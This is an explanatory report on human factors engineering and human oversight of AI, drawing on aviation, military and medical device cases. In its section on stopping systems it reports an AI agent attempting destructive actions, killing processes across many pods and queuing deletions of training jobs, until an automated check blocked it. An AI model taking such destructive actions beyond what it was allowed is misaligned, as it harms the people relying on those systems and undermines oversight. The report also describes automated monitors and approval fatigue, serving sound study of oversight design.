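# Why human factors engineering has so little presence in frontier AI safety work

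## What is human factors engineering, and which jobs do people do when they oversee AI?

Human factors engineering, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that measures what people can and cannot reliably do with a machine, and designs equipment, tasks and procedures to fit them. Its specialists have an established role in designing military aircraft, airliners and medical devices, partly because regulators and defence ministries require their work. Frontier AI labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also need people to approve what an AI system is about to do, rate its answers, follow up warnings about it and, if necessary, stop it. Yet few of the people who design these jobs come from human factors engineering. Why is that, and would human oversight of AI catch more if more of them did?

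The International Ergonomics Association, the field's world body, adopted its official definition in August 2000. According to that definition, which FEES's *What is ergonomics?* reproduces, ergonomists study how people interact with the other elements of a system and apply what they learn to "optimize human well-being and overall system performance". Alphonse Chapanis, one of the field's founders, distinguished human factors from human factors engineering in a 1991 article, which appears in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E*. He defined human factors as the body of knowledge about human abilities and limits, and human factors engineering as the application of that knowledge to design. For example, the fact that tired eyes misread small print is part of human factors, and printing the dose on a medicine bottle in large type for that reason is human factors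 engineering.

### The B-17 and its controls

Chapanis joined the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, in 1942, while still a graduate student. He was its first psychologist, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, by the engineering psychologist Roscoe (1997), gives the fullest account of his best-known case. In 1943 the laboratory did not know why pilots and copilots of three aircraft types, including the B-17 bomber, frequently pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to pull in the flaps (the hinged wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly). Accident reports of the time increasingly used the term "pilot error".

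Chapanis looked at the cockpits and found the wheel and flap controls side by side, in most cases as identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. He also looked at the C-47, a transport aircraft, where the two controls were apart and worked in quite different ways. C-47 copilots never made the mistake. This comparison strengthens the diagnosis, since carelessness or poor training would presumably have affected C-47 crews as well. The wartime remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a small wedge on the end of the flap control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. Roscoe writes that crews in the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, and that shape-coded controls became standard worldwide after the war. Roscoe wrote half a century later, largely from memory and correspondence, and gives no accident counts,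 so his account is better evidence for a way of thinking than for the size of an effect.

Roscoe also writes that an organisation can improve performance by redesigning the machine, selecting better operators or training them. In his view, redesign can make the largest and most abrupt difference, but selection and training are easier for the managers who run a system day to day. Training has to make up for more when the machine is harder to operate.

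The discipline soon had a permanent group in the US military. *50 Years of Human Engineering*, a history of the US Air Force's human engineering group, dates the directive for a Psychology Branch at the Aero Medical Laboratory to May 1945. The branch, led by Lieutenant Colonel Paul Fitts, had 56 people in its first year. Chapanis and two colleagues published the field's first textbook in 1949.

### Seven concepts

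*Workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A driver who turns down the radio to look for a house number in the dark frees some of that capacity.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A passenger who wakes up on the motorway and must immediately say which exit to take lacks it, even with a good map, good eyesight and intelligence, because they haven't followed the journey.

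People become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. For example, someone waiting at a window for a delivery van looks up at every engine for the first ten minutes, but an hour later can miss the van when it pulls up outside.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking other evidence. For example, a driver may turn into a closed street because the satnav route goes that way, or a writer may send a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related tendency called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

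*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. People under-rely on a smoke alarm when they ignore it during a real fire because toast has set it off so often. They over-rely on it when they take its silence as proof of safety, unaware that the battery died years ago.

*Function allocation* means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. With a washing machine, the person sorts the colours and picks the programme, while the machine controls the heat and timing. Roscoe writes that engineering psychologists work backwards from the goal of the whole system, asking whether a person or a machine would perform each function more reliably and cheaply. He adds that "people are poor watchkeepers", and that having machines monitor people, once a radical idea, has become a cornerstone of system design. In much of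 AI oversight, people monitor machines instead.

*Task analysis* is a step-by-step breakdown of what a person must notice, decide and do. For a parent giving a child fever medicine, the steps include reading the child's weight off a scale, finding the right row on the label, remembering when the last dose was and measuring the new one. Writing out the steps makes it easy to see that the weak point is remembering the last dose, since nothing on the bottle records it.

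### Neighbouring fields

AI companies employ many people who study users, so it matters what those people are trying to find out. User experience research studies whether a product is easy and pleasant to use. Human-computer interaction is the academic study of how people use computers and their interfaces. Human factors engineering studies whether people can do a task reliably, including when they are tired or busy, and what happens when they fail.

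Human factors engineering has loose boundaries. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *About HFES* counts user experience and interface design among the disciplines that make up the field, and NASA's definition includes human-computer interaction. The US Food and Drug Administration wants devices that users "accept willingly and operate safely in realistic conditions", which covers both liking and safety. But a design that users like can be less safe. Suppose a software company shortens a security warning to one line and a large green button. Users may well find it easier and complain less, but a human factors engineer would want to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

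Human systems integration is the broader management process by which defence programmes bring human factors, staffing, training and safety into the design of a system. In *Human Systems Integration*, Schwartz, Handley and colleagues list seven domains that the process has to balance, including human factors engineering. For instance, a programme might accept an awkward control panel and compensate with longer training, but somebody has to recognise that trade-off and decide whether it is a good one.

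### Four jobs in overseeing AI

Human oversight is the work of people who check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide it into monitoring and intervening, and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also insist that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign someone the role, train them for it and give them the understanding and power to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that some overseers are subject experts, such as doctors, while others are trained to detect AI failures. The four jobs described next make quite different demands on the people who do them.

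**Approving an agent's actions.** An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many coding agents pause before certain steps and ask the user to approve or reject a command, a change to a file or a connection to an outside service. The user has to judge whether the action fits the task and whether it could do damage. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

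Users know roughly what to look for. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Only 31.8% said they check which file the request names. Even then, a request may not contain enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a short setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

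Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The decisions have no time limit, but each pause delays the user's project. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly capable of saying no. The 97% does not by itself prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, which found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of action without close review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for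 this habit of accepting requests without reading them after many routine ones. The habit is hard for others to spot because, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes, a person can keep approving requests while paying only superficial attention.

The job is also changing quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The check blocks risky actions and lets safe ones go ahead. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. So these users are approving actions less often, with more at stake each time.

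**Rating outputs.** Labs and their contractors pay people to judge AI answers, and use the judgements to train or measure models. The rater has to notice factual errors, missed instructions and an unsuitable tone, often in text that reads fluently. A *Guardian* investigation from September 2025, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater on Google's Gemini models whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Google replied that raters help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If so, hurried ratings still distort the measurements, which is a concern when they measure safety. OpenAI also uses paid raters, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz,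 2026), which relies on an article by 404 Media.

Other rating work is slower and more skilled. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a writer who took jobs through Mercor, which sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On her first project, she and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. On her next project, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, and kept going until she had to sleep. Nobody on the first project told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. A rater in that position is unlikely to learn which of her errors mattered.

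**Sorting alerts.** An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads what an AI system does and flags what looks dangerous. A staff member then decides which alerts are real and which deserve action. Anthropic has a safety pipeline of this kind. In a study of flagged sessions, the company used a model to grade how severe the harm was in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A human sorter would need to judge much the same things. The sorter needs the session's history as well as the alert, because deleting a database could be an accident or what the user asked for.

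How often alerts come depends on where the designers set the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical monitors, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. Over an eight-hour shift, the first reviewer has 96 minutes per alert and the second has just under one. The second reviewer sees more actions but may well catch fewer problems. The paper treats human attention as a limited resource that the monitor's designer allocates. A sorter who looks only at alerts will also never see what the monitor missed.

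**Stopping or rolling back a system** means deciding that an AI system must halt or return to an earlier state or version. Users do this routinely when they interrupt an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, 65% named a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, and only 34% named a risky or destructive command. They are steering the work at least as much as guarding against harm. When the problem is more serious, staff at a lab or at a company that uses its models may have to take a whole service offline. They need to notice a pattern across many cases and weigh the harm of waiting against the disruption a false alarm would cause everyone who relies on the service.

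Interruptions are fairly rare even among ordinary users. In a study of its own usage records from February 2026, which jc-aiwiki summarises, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages) and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without individual approvals more often, so part of their job has shifted from approving actions to deciding when to interrupt. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read, understand and object, and some actions leave even less. At Anthropic, Claude once attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automated check stopped it before execution, but without that check, a person who noticed a minute later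 could only have tried to repair the damage.

Sometimes the machine hands the decision to a person. If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program can go back to asking the user for each approval. Gaube and colleagues stress that a safe handover needs sufficient situation awareness, but the user may have very little. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. When one of them comes back to him with a request, the agent waits for his answer, but he first has to work out what it has been doing.

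## What do defence and aviation require of human factors specialists?

Machines do most of the work in air defence and airline flying, but for decades crews and pilots have occasionally had to take over suddenly, with a few seconds to decide whether the machine is right. In both fields, government rules require the organisations that build the machines to study the crews' and pilots' jobs. Even so, designers assumed too much about the people at the controls of a US missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and of two new Boeing airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019.

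### From MANPRINT to DoD Instruction 5000.95

The US Army set up its Manpower and Personnel Integration programme, or MANPRINT, in 1985 and 1986. The engineering psychologist Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier Army human factors work focused narrowly on getting the interface between the user and the hardware right. MANPRINT also covered how many soldiers a system would need, what abilities they should have and how they would learn to use it. General Max Thurman, the programme's main sponsor, warned against building a system first and then finding people to man it.

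Policy for the whole Department of Defense developed more slowly. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment and Acquisition Workforce Resources* (Gaither, 2024) traces its growth. In 2018 the policy took up two pages at the back of a general instruction on buying equipment. A 2019 law made an under secretary responsible for managing human systems integration across the department's programmes, and in April 2022 the department issued a separate 16-page instruction, DoD Instruction 5000.95.

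The instruction assigns most of the duties to the programme manager, the official who runs the development and purchase of a system. The work has to start with the first statement of what users need and continue until the department disposes of the system. The manager's duties include writing a management plan and arranging task analyses, an analysis of human error, tests with users under operational conditions and a training strategy.

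The plan has to balance seven domains:

- human factors engineering
- manpower, the number of people the system needs
- personnel, the aptitudes and experience those people must have
- training
- safety and occupational health
- force protection and survivability, which includes the risk of fire from one's own side
- habitability, meaning living conditions such as berths and washing facilities

DAU's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for acquisition staff, has human factors specialists review the options before a programme chooses a design. They later check that engineers have divided the requirements sensibly among hardware, software and people, and that the detailed design meets human factors requirements. Under the instruction, they also join the working groups that draft and review programme documents, and they report to senior officials.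 They have several chances to object, but their role is to advise, while the programme manager runs the programme and senior officials approve the plan.

Two military standards turn this policy into work for contractors. MIL-STD-1472 sets design criteria, such as the size and labelling of controls. MIL-STD-46855 covers the process of analysing what people will have to do, designing for it and testing the result. A contract that applies MIL-STD-46855 can require the company to deliver a human engineering programme plan, an analysis of critical tasks, and test plans and reports. DAU advises programmes to write such requirements into the contract and its statement of work, since a contractor is unlikely to do the work unpaid. A newer industry standard, SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), numbers each of its requirements so that a programme can pick the ones that suit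 its size and type. This flexibility makes sense for a small purchase, but it also allows a programme that is short of time to require less human factors work.

Policy on human systems integration is more developed than the workforce that carries it out. An assessment that the Pentagon commissioned in 2018 called for career paths, certification and standard practices for people who do this work. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* recommends that only certified professionals oversee it.

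Instruction 5000.95 appears to have remained in force through the start of the Pentagon's acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon's web page on human systems integration uses the name Department of War, which the administration introduced in September 2025, and still takes its definition of the field from the instruction. This is fairly weak evidence, because official web pages often lag behind policy.

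### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and has been in service since 1984. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system. Patriot's radar detects objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

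The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and classification mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the response, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic operation.

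During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three airmen died.

The Tornado was returning to its base when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The rules of engagement let the Patriot crew fire in self-defence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds to decide. That left little time to look for evidence that the classification was wrong, and if it was right, waiting could have killed them. The Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, including how Patriot classified targets, the firing rules, the autonomous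 operation of the batteries and the fact that the Tornado was not broadcasting the signal that identifies a friendly aircraft.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Under this arrangement, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

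An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The design also contributed, because making a launcher ready only prepared it to fire in one mode but was in effect an order to fire in the other. Better training might have helped the director remember the difference, but a separate firing step would have made the mistake much harder to make.

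### What the human factors analysis found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the operators' job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and wanted to know how to make sure they were alert at the right moment. Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war.

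Patriot's designers had automated more and more functions and left the operators with whatever remained. Nobody had paid much attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Instead, the Army taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. It also drilled them in fixed routines and often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions, and together these practices led to automation bias.

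Hawley is not a neutral source, because he had warned the Army about over-reliance on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and the shootings seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reached a similar conclusion. According to SpaceNews, the board thought the Army had given Patriot too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

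Other researchers explain the same events differently. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootings as one of four case studies of how software contributes to military accidents. He argues that accidents become more likely when operators can give feedback only at the final testing stage, too late to change the basic design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with AEGIS, the Navy's air defence system, and emphasises training, processes and policies, arguing that two organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The explanations are compatible. Late feedback helps explain why the Army fielded a system with known faults, and the Army's training helps explain why its crews trusted it anyway.

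It is harder to explain why MANPRINT did not catch the problem. After the shootings, the Army officer responsible for Patriot's requirements pointed out that specialists had been doing MANPRINT work on the system for more than 20 years, and asked how they had missed all this. Hawley reviewed two decades of their assessments and concluded that the criticism was justified. His explanation has several parts:

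- Patriot entered service before MANPRINT existed, so its basic concept was already fixed.
- The specialists kept using the same methods while the job changed. They looked at controls, displays and symbols, and gave questionnaires to experienced users. Meanwhile, the operators had gone from controlling the system to supervising it.
- When tests did show that people were performing badly, officials often set the results aside as training problems to fix later. Most of those problems never got fixed.
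- Each domain had its own experts, and nobody was responsible for problems that fell between them, such as automation that made the operators' training inadequate.

Operators who have never seen the automation fail do not know what they would miss, so they cannot report it in a questionnaire. A test would have to include such a failure and measure how many operators noticed it in time.

Army leaders accepted that the Patriot system can be wrong, added another layer of oversight to firing decisions and taught crews how to question its classifications. During the war, the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches, and it still held that authority in 2017.

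The changes had limits. A 2006 test of new software produced more simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and many of the same human performance problems. The MANPRINT team came under what Hawley calls "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. The test's independent evaluator could require a plan to repair faulty equipment, but judged that it had no authority to make the Army's training commands fix poor training. Ten years later, Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He adds that the formal requirement for "positive human control" had little practical effect because developers could claim to meet it by having someone sit at the console.

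### What aircraft makers have to show about flight crews

In civil aviation the regulator sets the requirement. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. One condition is rule 14 CFR 25.1302, which covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crew members can safely perform all the tasks that go with the equipment's intended functions. It must show this for each system "individually and in combination with other such systems". The equipment must also behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their own errors.

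The words "in combination" matter because two alarms that are clear on their own can confuse a crew when they sound together. A related rule, 25.1322, therefore requires that crews be able to detect and understand alerts even when several appear at once.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a test of how well these rules work. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function. When a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots countered the movement with the switches on their control wheels, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

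On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and relied on the pilots to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reconstructs Boeing's reasoning. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

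The panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It was also an instruction to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. Airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect a fault. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond, and a NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumed. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

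Boeing did use a simulator to test how pilots would respond to a faulty MCAS. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes the tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing moved the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose dropping. But the simulation left out the sensor failure that would cause the fault, along with that failure's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts told the crews that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had several problems to diagnose at once, rather than the single one in the simulator, and no indication of which mattered most.

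Boeing's analysis rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A higher rating would have brought stricter safety requirements.

The first unwanted MCAS movements on the accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, more than twice the assumed response time. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 such movements over six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure for a runaway stabiliser required, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

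A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same sensor fault. They worked out that the stabiliser was moving by itself, switched off the motor, went through three checklists and landed safely. Their flight showed that pilots could survive the failure, which could support a case for better training, but Boeing's analysis required nearly every crew to respond correctly and quickly. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. In the agency's press release, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

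### Where the specialists were

Human factors specialists should have helped assess MCAS under Rule 25.1302. The official certification record suggested that the rule applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to it, so nobody assessed MCAS against the rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that nobody had marked MCAS as needing extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human factors tests for it.

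Part of the reason is that the FAA certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. For a changed model, the manufacturer has to examine the changes and the areas they affect. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. They designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing without updating the system safety assessment. Each step looked small, and nobody fully reassessed the workload pilots would face if MCAS failed alongside other problems.

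The FAA was poorly placed to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it had "very few" human factors experts on its certification staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that certified designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated them to that unit, where the review found signs of undue pressure on staff. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, and Boeing had removed its description from the draft flight crew manual.

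The panel recommended that the FAA hire more human factors specialists and involve them throughout certification. It also wanted manufacturers to have safety staff who are independent of the design team and have the authority to influence the design. The NTSB's seven recommendations included reassessing Boeing's assumptions with all the likely alerts present, and developing better ways to test such assumptions with the help of human factors experts. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that methods for assessing human error in a design were unsatisfactory.

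In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, which covers software like MCAS. It also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners whose crew alerts did not meet the current standard. Congress lifted that deadline in December 2022 for the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, in return for other safety improvements.

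### Comparing the two systems

| | US defence | US civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who demands the work? | The Pentagon, as the buyer | The FAA, as the regulator |
| When does it start? | With the first statement of what users need | During certification; for a changed model, mainly for the changes and what they affect |
| What evidence does the developer hand over? | Plans, task and error analyses, and results of user tests | Safety assessments, analyses, and simulator and flight test results |
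| Who can stop the project? | Senior acquisition officials, with advice from specialists | The FAA, by refusing to certify the design |

The defence rules require human factors work to start early, which helps with a new system, but Patriot and the 737 MAX both grew out of older designs. Their developers added automation in steps, and no step led anyone to study the operator's or pilot's job again from the beginning. A rule that applies only to new products, or only to changes the developer considers important, can miss this kind of gradual shift.

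Both organisations also produced a great deal of evidence, but neither measured how often ordinary operators would catch the machine's mistake in the time available, with everything else that would be happening. Patriot's specialists assessed displays, and Boeing tested whether pilots could counter a moving stabiliser. A realistic test with representative users, of the kind regulators expect from medical device makers, would have been the obvious way to find out how often operators would catch the mistake.

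These failures don't show that the mandates are useless, because accidents that good design prevented leave no investigation reports. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, but many things contributed to that record, so it doesn't prove that human factors rules work. The rules did give investigators a standard for judging Boeing and the FAA, and frontier AI labs have no comparable mandate.

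Reviewers need both the power to stop a project and enough information to know what they are approving. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but the documents it received did not explain to its technical staff how MCAS worked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. In 2006, Patriot's specialists knew about the failures but could not hold up the release.

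## How do medical device makers show that people can use a product safely?

Before a riskier medical device goes on sale, its maker has people like its future users carry out the most dangerous tasks while observers record what goes wrong. Patriot and the 737 MAX lacked this kind of test. In the United States, the process follows *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised it in August 2026. The revision updated definitions and advice on paperwork but left the process largely unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a similar process under the name usability engineering, which the FDA treats as another term for human factors engineering.

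### The trouble with infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as morphine, insulin or chemotherapy drugs into a patient at a programmed rate. A nurse usually enters the rate and duration, so one extra zero can mean ten times the intended dose.

From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of injuries, deaths and other adverse events involving these pumps, according to its white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. The FDA put 14 in its most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Medical Xpress (2010) reported 710 deaths over five years, while Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reported more than 500. US hospitals and clinics had more than two million pumps, and a report doesn't prove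 that the pump caused the harm, so the reports are better evidence of what kinds of things went wrong than of how often.

Doctors and nurses had often assumed that they had mistyped an instruction, much as accident reports had once blamed B-17 pilots. FDA officials came to believe that software and design were behind many of the incidents. One pump had a fault called key bounce, which sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and entering pounds as kilograms could more than double the dose. The same problems kept appearing across manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA decided that dealing with them case by case wasn't working. In April 2010 it launched an initiative, asking manufacturers for much more evidence about design, including tests with users.

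### Finding the critical tasks

The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, what they will use it for, and where. A hospital pump's users include nurses and maintenance technicians, while a home pump's users also include patients and relatives with no clinical training. The setting might be dark, noisy or full of similar equipment, and the FDA wants manufacturers to design for those conditions.

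Analysts then do a task analysis. For each step in using the device, they ask what mistakes a user might make, what would make those mistakes more likely, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. They also search complaint files, recall records and the FDA's incident database for mistakes people have made with similar devices. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists many examples, such as a nurse pausing the pump and forgetting to restart it, hitting a key twice, or missing an alarm because of background noise. If the pump's dose limits don't suit the treatment, nurses may have to override the limits so often that they stop paying attention to them. This closely resembles approval fatigue among users of coding agents.

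The manufacturer picks out the critical tasks from the full list of tasks. These are the ones, such as programming the dose, that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. The choice depends on how severe the harm could be, not on how likely the mistake is. The FDA's reasons are that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and that nobody anticipates many of these errors until they watch people use the device. By this standard, countering a faulty MCAS would have been a critical task no matter how quickly Boeing expected pilots to react.

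### Redesigning before the final test

The FDA ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. The best is to remove it through design, for instance with a connector that cannot fit the wrong part. The next best is a protective measure in the device, such as an alert when the battery runs low. Written warnings and training come last, because the manual may not be at hand when the user needs it, and people forget what they learned.

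Manufacturers test their changes early, in small studies called formative evaluations. They can use rough mock-ups, recruit their own employees and ask participants to think aloud. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC 62366-2, a companion to the main standard, suggests five to eight participants can uncover many of the problems. The team then changes the design and tests it again. A confusing menu is much cheaper to fix at this stage than after the software is finished.

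### The validation test

The final test, which the standard calls a summative evaluation, has stricter rules. Participants must represent the real users, perform every critical task and work with the final design, including its labels and instructions. The conditions must also be realistic, so a nurse might have to program a pump in dim light while alarms sound and someone distracts her.

Several rules are meant to keep the test from being too easy. The manufacturer's employees cannot take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Participants get the same training as customers would, then wait an hour or even several days so that they have time to forget some of it. They can consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells them to. Thinking aloud is no longer acceptable because people don't normally use devices that way.

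The manufacturer has to define success for each task in advance. Observers then record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. Afterwards an interviewer asks the participant about each problem. Both observation and interviews are necessary because a participant may make errors without noticing them, or do everything correctly but find a control confusing.

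The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical infusion pump. Three participants began to purge the tubing (flush fluid through it) while it was still connected to the patient, and the observers couldn't tell why. In interviews, the three explained that the purge options on the screen had confused them, and two participants who had made no error mentioned the same problem. The manufacturer could not have identified this problem from a success rate alone. It changed the screen and repeated the test, and nobody made the mistake.

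Some errors remain. In another of the FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but said, "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this risk because further redesign was unlikely to change the habit and the meter's benefits outweighed the danger. The manufacturer still has to describe such errors in its report, along with their causes, the harm they could do and any changes it made.

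### What can 15 participants show?

The FDA generally expects at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump used by both nurses and patients at home needs at least 30. Other regulators that rely on IEC 62366 do not specify a number, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter on usability testing.

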